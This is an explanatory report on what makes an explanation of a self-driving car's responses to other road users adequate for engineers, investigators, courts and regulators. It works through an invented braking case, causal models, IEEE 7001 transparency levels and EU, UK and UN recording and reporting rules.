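# Explaining a self-driving car's responses to other road users: what counts as sufficient for regulators and engineers

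## How a self-driving car responds to other road users, and what it means to explain that

A self-driving car's software steers, accelerates and brakes using data from cameras and other sensors. Much of what the car does is a response to other people. It slows for a cyclist, waits for a gap in oncoming traffic, or moves over because a van is edging out of a side street. When such a response ends in a crash or a near miss, somebody has to explain it, and the explanation has to cover both what the other people did and what the software forecast they would do. Researchers call the self-driving car whose behaviour is being explained the *ego vehicle*. The other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the scene are the *road users* (research papers usually call them "agents").

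### From sensors to steering

For more than two decades, most engineers built the ego vehicle's software as a chain of separate modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes in turn. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction uses that list to forecast where each road user will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed that look safe and comfortable given those forecasts, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

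An investigator cares about the data passed between modules. If the log holds the object list, the forecasts and the chosen path as separate records, an engineer can check whether perception missed a cyclist or prediction misjudged where the cyclist was going. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, agree that modular systems are easier to explain and debug, but note that each module passes its errors on to the next. If the forecast is wrong, the car can hit someone even when the planner works as designed.

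An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands or a planned path. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the modular approach had been "so much easier to debug" but that writing human values into code had proved very hard.

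The label "end-to-end" covers a wide range of systems, though. Many current ones keep recognisable internal structure, such as object lists and maps of occupied space. Guan, Liu and colleagues, in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), count them as end-to-end because training tunes all of that structure towards the final driving plan. The robotaxi company Waymo runs a hybrid. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals flow through the whole model, but the model still produces explicit objects and road elements, and a single component both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. A separate layer then checks that path. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that decisions in a pure end-to-end system are hard to understand. It is defending its own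 design against its competitors', but the checking layer does add something to explain, since a manoeuvre may come from the planner or from the check that overruled it.

When a self-driving system has no module that outputs forecasts, researchers have to extract them from the network's internal activity. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take that activity as input. Each probe had to identify which cell of an 8-by-8 grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, the driving models often formed a usable forecast of the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers replaced a mistaken internal forecast with the correct one, the ego vehicle's plan tended to shift towards a safer path, which is decent evidence that the forecasts help to cause the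 plan, at least in these models. The models used clean lists of vehicle positions rather than camera images, and the researchers also had to read the plans out with probes, so the result is limited as evidence about production cars.

### Why interaction makes explanation hard

Other road users react to a self-driving car, so forecasting their movements first and planning the car's own afterwards is not a sound approach. When the car merges into dense traffic, for example, whether a gap opens depends on whether the driver alongside yields, which depends partly on how the car moves. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a circular dependency, in which the planner needs a forecast in order to plan, but the right forecast depends on the plan. A planner that treats the forecast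 as fixed tends to find no gap and stay still, which roboticists call the frozen-robot problem. More accurate forecasting does not solve this problem. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) points out that forecasting without accounting for the car's own plan amounts to assuming that nobody will react to the car.

Newer planners therefore make a separate forecast for each of several candidate plans and compare the outcomes. Distelzweig and colleagues save computing time by making one forecast per driving intention, such as merging early or merging late. They assume that people respond to the manoeuvre rather than its exact path. Mustafa and colleagues warn that such planners may make the opposite error and drive too aggressively because they predict that everyone else will give way. Their own planner samples several possible reactions to each candidate plan. It can also favour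 actions that reveal what another driver intends, as a person does by inching forward in a merge to see whether the next car will hold back.

An explanation of a manoeuvre may have to cite an event that the software forecast but that never happened, or even something no sensor detected. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a car that turned in front of another vehicle with priority. The other vehicle had stopped, and the turning car's software had inferred that a third vehicle, hidden from view, was blocking the other vehicle's way.

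Plans that the ego vehicle rejected are harder to explain, because the reasons for rejecting them depend on how people would have reacted had the vehicle carried them out. Replaying the recorded drive does not help much, because the recorded traffic is, in Waymo's words, "completely indifferent to your actions". To find out whether earlier braking would have caused a rear-end collision, an investigator needs a simulation in which the driver behind reacts, and the answer is only as reliable as the model of that driver.

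### An invented case

A small, made-up example allows exact arithmetic. A self-driving car is travelling along a street at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) and can brake at 7 m/s². A pedestrian comes into view 20 m ahead, from behind a parked van. The pedestrian behaves identically in every version of the example.

Two other cars affect how the ego vehicle responds. One is following close behind. The planner forecasts that braking hard would cause a rear-end collision, so it waits until 1.3 s after the pedestrian appears to brake. With a clear road behind, it would brake after 0.5 s. The other car is in the next lane, where it prevents the ego vehicle from swerving around the pedestrian.

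The ego vehicle covers 15.6 m in 1.3 s at 12 m/s, which leaves 4.4 m for braking. A full stop needs 12² / (2 × 7), or about 10.3 m. The ego vehicle is 5.9 m short and reaches the pedestrian at √(12² − 2 × 7 × 4.4), or about 9.1 m/s.

In January 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an evaluation of a real crash like this in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), a Waymo car struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, as reported in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

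### Four questions that sound like one

A request to explain the invented crash could be a request for any of four things.

The log records what happened: the pedestrian appeared at 20 m, braking began 1.3 s later, and impact followed at 9.1 m/s. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) classes "what" questions as non-causal, separate from "why", "why not" and "what if" questions. It is easy to stop at describing what happened without noticing that the cause is missing. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "the car stopped because it ground to a halt", which uses "because" but doesn't give a cause.

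The ego vehicle braked because of the pedestrian, and braked late because of the car behind. An explanation of why it braked late can cite a mechanism (the forecast of a rear-end collision delayed the braking) or a purpose (the ego vehicle waited to avoid being hit from behind). Ordinary readers seem to like explanations that cite a purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people explain a vehicle's behaviour in 14 driving scenarios and 382 others rate the explanations, and the raters judged purpose-based ones significantly better than counterfactual ones. But those ratings measure how satisfying people find an explanation, and a sensible, well-worded purpose may still be untrue of the software.

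*Why did it not do something else?* The self-driving car had two obvious alternatives: braking at 0.5 s, which the car behind ruled out, and swerving, which the car in the next lane ruled out. Explaining the delay in braking therefore does not answer someone who asks why the car did not swerve.

Causal facts alone cannot settle who was at fault, because fault depends on what each party ought to have done. The driver behind may have been following too closely. Perhaps software should never weigh a pedestrian's safety against a dented bumper, or perhaps 12 m/s was too fast for passing a parked van. The driver in the next lane did nothing wrong, even though their presence helped cause the crash.

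### Counterfactuals and causal models

The "why" and "why not" answers above rely on *counterfactuals*, which are statements of what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. For example, if no car had been close behind, the ego vehicle would have stopped in time. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on counterfactuals, in which "c caused e" means roughly that without c there would have been no e. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of debate have cast doubt on every simple version of this idea. One problem is that, without c, a backup cause might still have produced e.

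Even a simple counterfactual needs a rule for what else changes when one thing is altered. A *structural causal model* supplies this rule with a set of equations, each of which defines how one variable is produced from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The height of the flame equals the gas level multiplied by 1 if someone has pressed the igniter and 0 if not, and the flame in turn determines how well the meat cooks. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. If the flame is set to low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays the same.

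The invented case fits into three equations, in which each of the two cars counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

- Delay = 0.5 + 0.8 × Car behind
- Distance left = 20 − 12 × Delay
- Impact speed² = Car in next lane × (12² − 2 × 7 × Distance left), or zero if the bracket is negative

With both cars present, the equations reproduce the crash at 9.1 m/s. Setting "Car behind" to 0 reduces the delay to 0.5 s, which leaves 14 m for braking. The ego vehicle needs 10.3 m, so it stops with 3.7 m to spare, and the counterfactual is true.

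Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, use the same approach with far more detailed equations for vehicle motion, collisions, control and planning. They run the planner in the world as observed, and again in a copy where another car never began its manoeuvre. If the two chosen actions differ by more than a set threshold, they conclude that the manoeuvre caused the response. An example output is that the red car's overtaking caused the green car to slow down because the green driver gives priority to safety. The reason given comes from an estimate of what the green driver valued, and the method assumes that drivers act to maximise some set of values.

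Only variables that the builder included in a model can count as causes. In the three equations above, speed is a constant, so it cannot count as a cause, even though at 9.9 m/s the ego vehicle would have stopped in time despite the late braking. *Causes and Explanations*, a standard work on the structural approach, argues that this dependence on the modeller is a virtue because it shifts the argument to which model represents the world better, as often happens in legal disputes. That seems right, provided the reader of an explanation can see which variables the model left out.

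Judea Pearl, the computer scientist most closely associated with these models, sorts causal questions into three levels. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he argues that information from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one.

- *Association* concerns what one observation indicates about another, written P(y | x). Example: in a fleet's driving logs, how often does the ego vehicle brake late when a car is close behind? A strong pattern would not show that the car behind delays the braking, since dense traffic might produce both.
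- *Intervention* concerns what happens if someone changes a thing, written P(y | do(x)). Example: if test engineers place a car close behind the ego vehicle in a thousand simulated runs, how much later does it brake?
- *Counterfactual* questions concern one event that has already happened, written P(y_x | x′, y′): the chance of outcome y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome y′. Example: in this crash, with this pedestrian at 20 m, would the ego vehicle have stopped had the road behind been clear?

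A thousand test runs are not enough to answer the last question, because they give an average over many scenes and the crash took place in one. Pearl compares this to a drug trial, where nobody can go back and see how the treated patients would have fared untreated. With software, an engineer who has the original inputs can often run the same planner again, but cannot do the same with the people around the car.

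The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to Pearl's division that the idea of an intervention already includes counterfactual reasoning, which blurs the line between the upper two levels. In response, *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) separates the simpler counterfactuals involved in interventions from counterfactuals in general. Observational data and a diagram of what influences what are enough to compute the probabilities of the simpler ones, while counterfactuals in general typically require the equations themselves. An investigator therefore needs the 0.8 s figure, not just a diagram with an arrow from "car behind" to "delay", to tell whether this particular pedestrian would have escaped.

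### Two senses of "sufficient"

In everyday speech, a sufficient explanation is one that is good enough for whoever asked. The research literature uses the term much more narrowly. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines a sufficient explanation as a minimal group of scene elements that reproduces the failure when all other elements are removed. An explanation can easily meet this definition without being good enough for the person who asked. An engineer can use such a group to reproduce the failure, but removing it from the full scene may not prevent the failure, because another group may produce it too. Below, *adequate explanation* refers to the everyday sense and *sufficient set* to the formal one.

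Whether an explanation is adequate depends on its reader. Engineers want to reproduce the failure and fix it, so in the invented case they need the rule that added 0.8 s of delay because a vehicle was following closely. Accident investigators have to establish what happened and why, sometimes from the vehicle's records alone. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with the International Telecommunication Union's "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road and there are no eyewitnesses.

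Regulators care less about how a car responded to one pedestrian than about whether every car running the same software would respond the same way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that regulators can use explanations to judge whether the developer tested enough, which is one way explanations become part of a *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

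A civil court decides who must pay. Pearl describes its usual test as a counterfactual one, under which the defendant is liable if the injury would more likely than not have been avoided but for the defendant's action. In the invented case, the pedestrian's lawyer would apply that test to the planner's extra 0.8 s, the manufacturer's lawyer would apply it to the driver behind, and the test would support both of them.

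## What published standards and guidance ask an explanation to contain

IEEE 7001-2021, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out separately what users, investigators, lawyers and others should be able to learn about an autonomous system. Its drafters knew of no earlier attempt at a standard on transparency. IEEE approved it in December 2021 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2022). It applies to care robots and chatbots as well as cars, and IEEE calls it an "umbrella" from which narrower standards might develop, including one for self-driving vehicles.

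### How IEEE 7001 defines and grades transparency

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the thinking behind the draft, which defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, with nothing false or deceptive in it, and relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour. Its form and level of detail must also be meaningful to the recipient. A pleasing account of why a car braked could be meaningful to the recipient but still fail the honesty requirement.

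The standard sets a separate scale for each of five groups of readers, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). For end users, the lower levels of the draft require a manual and then an interactive version of it, level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if...?". For the general public, level 1 requires that a machine identify itself as a machine. Safety certifiers get documents showing how the designer tested the system and, at higher levels, the source code and the materials needed to repeat the tests. The levels for lawyers and expert witnesses mostly concern the company, including its quality management, ethical risk assessment and audit trails. Accident investigators are the fifth group.

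A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare statement of compliance misleading, and anyone who receives one should ask which group and level it refers to.

The investigators' levels build on one another, so a system at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3.

| Level | What investigators must have |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident and can play them back |
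| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs (what the motors and brakes did) |
| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, plus the system's high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log |

These descriptions condense a table that Winfield and colleagues published when the standard was still a draft. Their table was already abbreviated and covered only robots, and the final standard may differ in detail. For example, the draft left level 5 for end users undefined, whereas IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every group. Anyone citing a level in a contract or an investigation report should use the wording of the final standard, which IEEE distributes through its GET programme.

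The draft bases the level on an ethical risk assessment, which weighs the harm a system could do, and sets no fixed level for cars. In one worked example, a fictional maker of hospital vacuum cleaners chooses level 3 because its robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Self-driving cars have many behaviours and depend on trained neural networks, so the same reasoning suggests level 4 or 5.

### The invented crash at levels 2, 3 and 4

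In the invented case, the self-driving car is going 12 m/s when the pedestrian appears 20 m ahead, and it brakes 1.3 s later because its planner predicts a rear-end collision.

A level 2 log would let an investigator reconstruct the movements. The sensor data would show the pedestrian, the car behind and the car in the next lane, and the actuator record would show when the ego vehicle braked. Since the ego vehicle needed 10.3 m to stop, the investigator could calculate that it had to brake within (20 − 10.3) / 12, or about 0.8 s, and that it braked half a second too late. The log would not explain the delay, because it would look the same whether the pedestrian detector was slow or the planner postponed braking. Running the recorded sensor data through the car's software again might show which happened, but level 2 does not require the manufacturer to supply that software.

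At level 3 the log might also contain "hold speed" at 0.5 s and "brake hard" at 1.3 s. The investigator would then know that the planner had chosen to hold speed at 0.5 s, but not whether it did so despite a reported pedestrian or because the detector had not yet reported one. The log's contents also depend on what the manufacturer counts as a high-level decision. If the logger records only changes of manoeuvre, "hold speed" will never appear.

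A level 4 log would add a reason, such as "hold speed: braking now would cause rear-end collision". An engineer needs this reason to find the rule that added 0.8 s. It would not help someone who asks why the car did not swerve, because level 4 covers reasons for the decisions a system made, not the options it rejected. A manufacturer could also log the rejected options, but would not score higher for doing so.

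### A logged reason can be false

To assess a system against any level, an assessor checks whether the required feature is demonstrably present. For level 4, that means checking that the log contains reasons, but the published levels include no method for finding out whether those reasons are the true ones.

Suppose a second car has the same crash, this time because its detector takes 1.2 s to recognise the pedestrian. A separate routine writes the log entries by matching each scene to a list of common reasons. Because there is a car close behind, it writes "braking now would cause rear-end collision". The two logs are identical, and both cars reach level 4. The second log breaks the honesty condition in the standard's definition, but an assessor who only checks that reasons are present will miss this.

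A draft format for this kind of recorder has the same gap. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder for robots that deal with people. An optional field holds a four-character decision code followed by the reason as free text. Each record ends with a checksum, which can reveal corrupted data but not a reason that was wrong from the start. The recorder is deliberately passive so that it cannot interfere with the robot, and it stores whatever reason the robot's controller sends.

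### Raw logs and interpreted accounts

Winfield and colleagues report that some of the people who worked on IEEE 7001 doubted that systems should interpret their own behaviour, because putting a log into context necessarily produces a system-generated interpretation, which could introduce biases or errors. A raw log avoids that risk. The second car above is an example of such an error, since it gives an inaccurate reason for its response despite having accurate sensor data.

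A log alone does not explain why a system acted as it did. Winfield and colleagues ask whether a system counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand what it does, as may happen with a deep neural network. IEEE's summary of the final standard describes a similar problem with driverless cars that carried only simple event recorders, whose data showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. The University of York's *4.4 Provision for investigation of incidents and accidents* treats access to data and the ability to interpret it as separate needs, but in July 2024 its practical advice on meeting them was still "to be determined".

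Raw logs can also be incomplete. Logging uses computing power that the car needs for driving, and *Fast or Accurate* (2022) concludes that developers will struggle to guarantee that a log captures every detail of an anomaly. Someone has to decide in advance what to leave out, and that decision reflects a view of what causes crashes. The survey by Omeiza and colleagues cites research that found existing event recorders inadequate for reconstructing a vehicle's behaviour when liability is at stake.

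The objection is a good reason to keep the raw log alongside the interpreted account, but little reason to drop the account. In the invented case, the entry about a rear-end collision is much easier to check if the log also includes the forecast, its time and the measured distance to the car behind. The stated reason is false if no such forecast existed at 0.5 s. A forecast at that time would make the reason possible but wouldn't prove it, because the forecast might not have affected the braking.

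### What the explanation should cover

IEEE 7001 grades what a system records and provides. A focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) started instead from the unwitnessed crash in its "Molly problem", and ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) asks what information the car should record of it. Balcombe (2021), who chaired the group, lists four questions for the driving software:

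- Did it understand the circumstances and situation?
- Did it understand the hazards?
- Did it successfully carry out an action to reduce the risk?
- Did its behaviour endanger people or property?

According to Swissinfo, the public survey built on the problem also included questions about whether the car detects that it has hit someone, stops and calls the emergency services. These questions about the minutes after the crash go beyond the investigators' levels in IEEE 7001, which cover only the time before and during an accident. A second set of slides by Balcombe (2021) reports that the overwhelming majority of respondents strongly and clearly expected the software to be able to recall such information. The group also took the problem to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles in September 2020, where ITU (2020) suggested that vehicle recorders should collect more data.

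"Understand" has to be restated in terms of recorded data before anyone can check it against a log. For the invented crash, the first two questions might become whether the object list contained the pedestrian and whether the software predicted that the pedestrian's path would cross the car's. The third question needs a separate answer for each of the two hazards, because waiting to brake reduced the risk from the car behind but increased the risk to the pedestrian. A usable answer would also have to state which hazard the planner prioritized.

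Guidance from the Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX) project divides an explanation's content by stage of the driving software. Omeiza and Kunze write in *2.8 Explainability* that an autonomous system should be able to explain what it has "seen", what it would do and what it has done. Because this includes what the system would do, an explanation can cover collisions that were forecast but never took place. Omeiza's doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), applies the approach to Molly's case and adds the road rules and traffic signs that the vehicle acted on.

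Some causes of a car's behavior lie outside the vehicle, in human decisions that on-board recorders don't capture. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes machine transparency from assurance transparency, which roughly means being able to trace and audit how people built and approved the system. If a car fails to yield, an investigator may need to know who decided to include or modify certain training data, and why. In the invented case, the investigator may need to know who allowed a forecast rear-end collision to delay braking for a pedestrian, and on what evidence.

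All this could be far too much information. The same work bases its standard on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation, which include giving the right amount of information, but acknowledges that researchers still have to establish how much that is.

### Who receives it, and when

Omeiza and Kunze sort readers into three classes. Class A consists of passengers, pedestrians and other road users, class B of developers and technicians, and class C of regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. The scheme includes developers and insurers, who have no group of their own in IEEE 7001. But class C is too broad to be a useful guide to what to write, because investigators and regulators need different things.

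The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) names its recipients more precisely and asks for explanations at two different times. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, wrote the recommendations after interviewing 32 experts. The recommendations are mainly for regulators and the company that submits a self-driving vehicle for approval.

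Under Recommendation 28, the company should design the vehicle so that its key decisions in a bounded test scenario can be explained, and should give the explanation to the approving authority as part of the safety case before approval. If one of the scenarios had included a pedestrian stepping out while another car followed closely, the authority could have learned about the 0.8 s rule before anyone was hurt.

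Recommendation 29 applies to collisions, near misses and other events that the company must report, "however caused". The explanation goes to collision investigators, to the regulator if it is considering a sanction, and to other parties with a legitimate need. Because near misses are included, the company would still have to explain the late braking if the pedestrian in the invented case had jumped clear unhurt.

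The recommendations had no legal force, though public opinion favoured them. The report cites a survey of 4,860 British people in which 91% agreed that companies must be able to explain their vehicles' actions and 92% that investigators must have all the data after a collision.

Courts also need explanations from more than one point in time. *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, describes an explanation given after the event, which covers how the system operated and what caused the harm. It also describes a "second-order" explanation, which covers what the manufacturer had explained earlier to users, before and during operation, and to certification bodies. A court looking at the invented crash might ask whether the manufacturer had ever disclosed that a car close behind could delay braking for a pedestrian.

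An explanation has to address what the claimant must prove. In a case against the producer, the claimant must prove that the system had a defect, such as a failed sensor or inadequate design or training for its surroundings, and that the defect caused the harm. A claim against a user usually requires fault, so the court may want to know what the user could see and whether they could have overridden the system. Courts may also need failure rates for the whole fleet, which an explanation of a single crash cannot provide.

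Buiten and colleagues point out that a court may need to know only whether the producer tested the system adequately for its environment and marketed it responsibly, not exactly what happened inside the software. They want to stop producers from escaping liability by claiming that, because the product is AI, nobody knows why it acted as it did. This approach seems right for deciding who is liable, but an engineer trying to prevent the next crash still needs to know what happened inside the software.

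They are also cautious about counterfactual explanations, because current techniques do not satisfactorily separate causation from correlation. This criticism applies to methods that search for input changes that would alter a model's output, not to a structural causal model with the right equations.

### How to tell whether it is good enough

Under Recommendation 29, the explanation should be "sufficient to identify and rectify causes of undesirable behaviours", which is the most practical criterion in any of these proposals. The UK Government does not prescribe a procedure for checking this, but the wording suggests that an engineer can make the repair the explanation implies and run the scene again. In the first invented car, removing the rule about rear-end collisions brings braking forward to 0.5 s and the car stops. In the second car, which has a slow detector, the same repair changes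 nothing, which shows that the logged reason is false. This method can catch an error that a check for level 4 would miss, though it is not foolproof, because a repair can work for reasons other than the stated one.

Elsewhere the same report sets a different benchmark, enough explainability to hold the company accountable, similar to what courts and police now need from human drivers. A court can weigh a driver's statement that "I was worried about the car behind me", but nobody can use it to repair anything. The report also says it may be impossible to know with certainty why an image-recognition system put a person in a particular category. It recommends that a new expert committee review how much explainability regulators need.

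Omeiza and Kunze describe two kinds of tests. Quantitative tests, such as changing an input and observing what happens, usually measure whether an explanation is faithful to how the system actually works. Qualitative tests usually rely on user studies and measure whether people find the explanation clear, plausible or reassuring. Researchers on autonomous driving have mostly used qualitative tests. In one such study of 101 people, those who received "why not" explanations generally did best on questions about the driving scenes, except for near misses. They were also the only group whose positive comments about trust increased. These results are useful for designing a passenger display, but they are not evidence that the explanations were true.

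Omeiza's thesis argues that explanations can help accident investigators when they are comprehensive and someone can guarantee that they are correct and faithful, but it concentrates on passengers. One of its methods trains a separate, simpler model to predict the vehicle's actions and then explains the prediction. The model was 75% accurate in testing, so in the other quarter of cases the method would explain an action the vehicle did not take.

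The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Content | Reader | Timing | Test of adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001, investigators' scale (Winfield and colleagues) | Sensor data, actions, decisions, reasons | Accident investigators | Recorded up to and during the accident | Whether the required feature is present |
| Molly questions (Balcombe) | Situation, hazards, action taken, outcome | Regulators and standards bodies, guided by the public | After a collision | None stated |
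| 2022 recommendations (UK Government) | Key decisions | Approving authority, operators, regulator, investigators | Before approval; after collisions and near misses | Whether it is enough to find and fix the cause |
| SAX guidance (Omeiza and Kunze) | What the system saw, planned and did | Three classes, from passengers to insurers | On demand | Faithfulness measures or user studies, with no pass mark |
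| Lawyers' needs (Buiten and colleagues) | Facts about defect, fault and causation; earlier disclosures | Courts and claimants | After harm, looking back at what people were told | Whether it supports the legal elements of a claim |

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) finds that no universally applicable definition or development guide for explainable systems exists. It combines earlier definitions into one, under which an explanation is information that contributes to a particular kind of reader's understanding of something, in a given context and for a given goal. A false reason could meet this definition if it left the reader feeling better informed, as the second car's log entry might. The paper also proposes requiring the explanation to be correct.

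## What the law makes manufacturers record, report and explain

IEEE 7001 and the 2022 British recommendations bind a manufacturer only if a law or contract adopts them, and the law varies by jurisdiction. As of December 2026, the European Union has detailed recording rules for a narrow range of vehicles. The United Nations has a broader regulation that is not yet in force, and Great Britain has a statute that still lacks most of its detail. The United States requires crash reports but no government approval before sale. These rules mostly require data, and sometimes a short narrative. Manufacturers usually have to give a causal explanation only when an investigator asks for one. None of the lists of required data now in force includes the car's forecast of what another road user would do, or the manoeuvres it considered and rejected.

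### The European Union: seventeen events to log

A manufacturer that wants to sell a fully automated vehicle in the EU first needs type approval, which is an authority's decision that the design meets the rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for the driving system. It covers automated parking and vehicles that work within a predefined area or on a fixed route. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical rules for parking but did not change the recording and reporting duties. It was also a step towards approving parking systems in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles still depend on a small-series scheme that allows 1,500 registrations of each type per year.

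While the driving system is active, it must log 17 types of event. These include switching the system on or off, messages to and from a remote operator, the start and end of emergency operation, a detected collision, and failures of the system or the vehicle. The system must also log a "minimal risk manoeuvre", a controlled stop to reduce danger, and the start, end or abandonment of a lane change. It has to keep most lane-change entries only if they occur in the 30 seconds before an emergency, a collision, an abandoned lane change or a signal that triggers the crash recorder.

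Each entry has a flag for the type of occurrence, the date, the GPS position, a time in whole seconds and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". The clock may be wrong by up to a second. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running.

In the invented crash, the log would record the start of emergency operation and, about 0.4 s later, the collision. It would probably have no entry for when the pedestrian came into view, because detecting a pedestrian is not one of the 17 occurrences. An investigator could not tell from the log that the car took 1.3 s to brake. Even an extra entry for the pedestrian might not help much, because the planner's rule added only 0.8 s to the delay, which is less than the permitted clock error.

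The reason field is the closest item in the EU list to IEEE 7001's level 4, but it applies only to listed occurrences. An entry for "start of emergency operation" might give the reason "pedestrian ahead". Holding speed for 1.3 s is not a listed occurrence, so the log has no entry for the reason for waiting. A manufacturer could treat the emergency as starting when the software recognised the danger, which would at least record the delay, but the definition of emergency operation does not clearly require this. The words "as appropriate" also let the manufacturer decide how much detail to give.

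A conventional crash recorder, if the vehicle has one, supplies some of the missing data, such as speed and braking. Investigators must be able to download its data together with the driving-system entries from at least the last 30 seconds before the crash signal. To protect privacy, this download omits the date, the clock time and anything that identifies the vehicle or its user. It instead gives each entry's time relative to the crash signal, but the regulation sets no precision requirement for these times.

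The regulation forbids manufacturers from putting the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside it. If the planner in the invented case delayed braking to protect its own passengers, it may have broken this rule. The manufacturer could reply that the planner was also protecting the people in the car behind, who were outside the vehicle too. An authority could settle the argument only by finding out what the planner had weighed, and the required log would not contain that.

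Manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay of any safety-critical occurrence, including a collision in which someone needs medical assistance. They have one month to report certain problems that they need to remedy, such as operation outside the conditions the system was designed for. Each year they must also send the approval authority data on a longer list of occurrences, expressed per hour or per kilometre.

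If the pedestrian had jumped clear, the emergency braking would count as a non-critical occurrence and might reach the authority only as part of a yearly rate. Authorities can request the supporting data, but they are unlikely to learn from a rate which event to ask about. The yearly report is more useful for systematic faults. In it, the manufacturer must show that it has adequately addressed any significant new safety problem, and how. This comes close to requiring the manufacturer to explain the cause, because it is hard to show that a repair is adequate without diagnosing the fault.

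### The UN regulation is not yet in force

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, voted to adopt rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the draft, numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 treaty on vehicle approvals object within six months. The rules therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

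*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes a parallel text that WP.29 also adopted, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It falls under a separate 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs, but that does not make it American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process for adopting some or all of such a text, and can notify WP.29 in writing if it cannot do so.

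Both texts depend heavily on the manufacturer's own argument for safety. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Authorities will audit the manufacturer's safety management over the system's whole life (UN News, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers will have to report critical and significant occurrences and fit a recorder.

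The UN recorder will probably capture more of the scene than the EU log does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) summarises a correction to the draft that makes images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. It also reports that the group working on recorders approved definitions for "detected objects" in February 2026. If the recorder stores those objects, an investigator could check whether the perception system had detected the pedestrian, and so distinguish the invented car with a slow detector from the one with a planner that chose to wait. WP.29 changed the recording specifications again in June, according to the same source, so anyone relying on a particular field or time window should check the final text.

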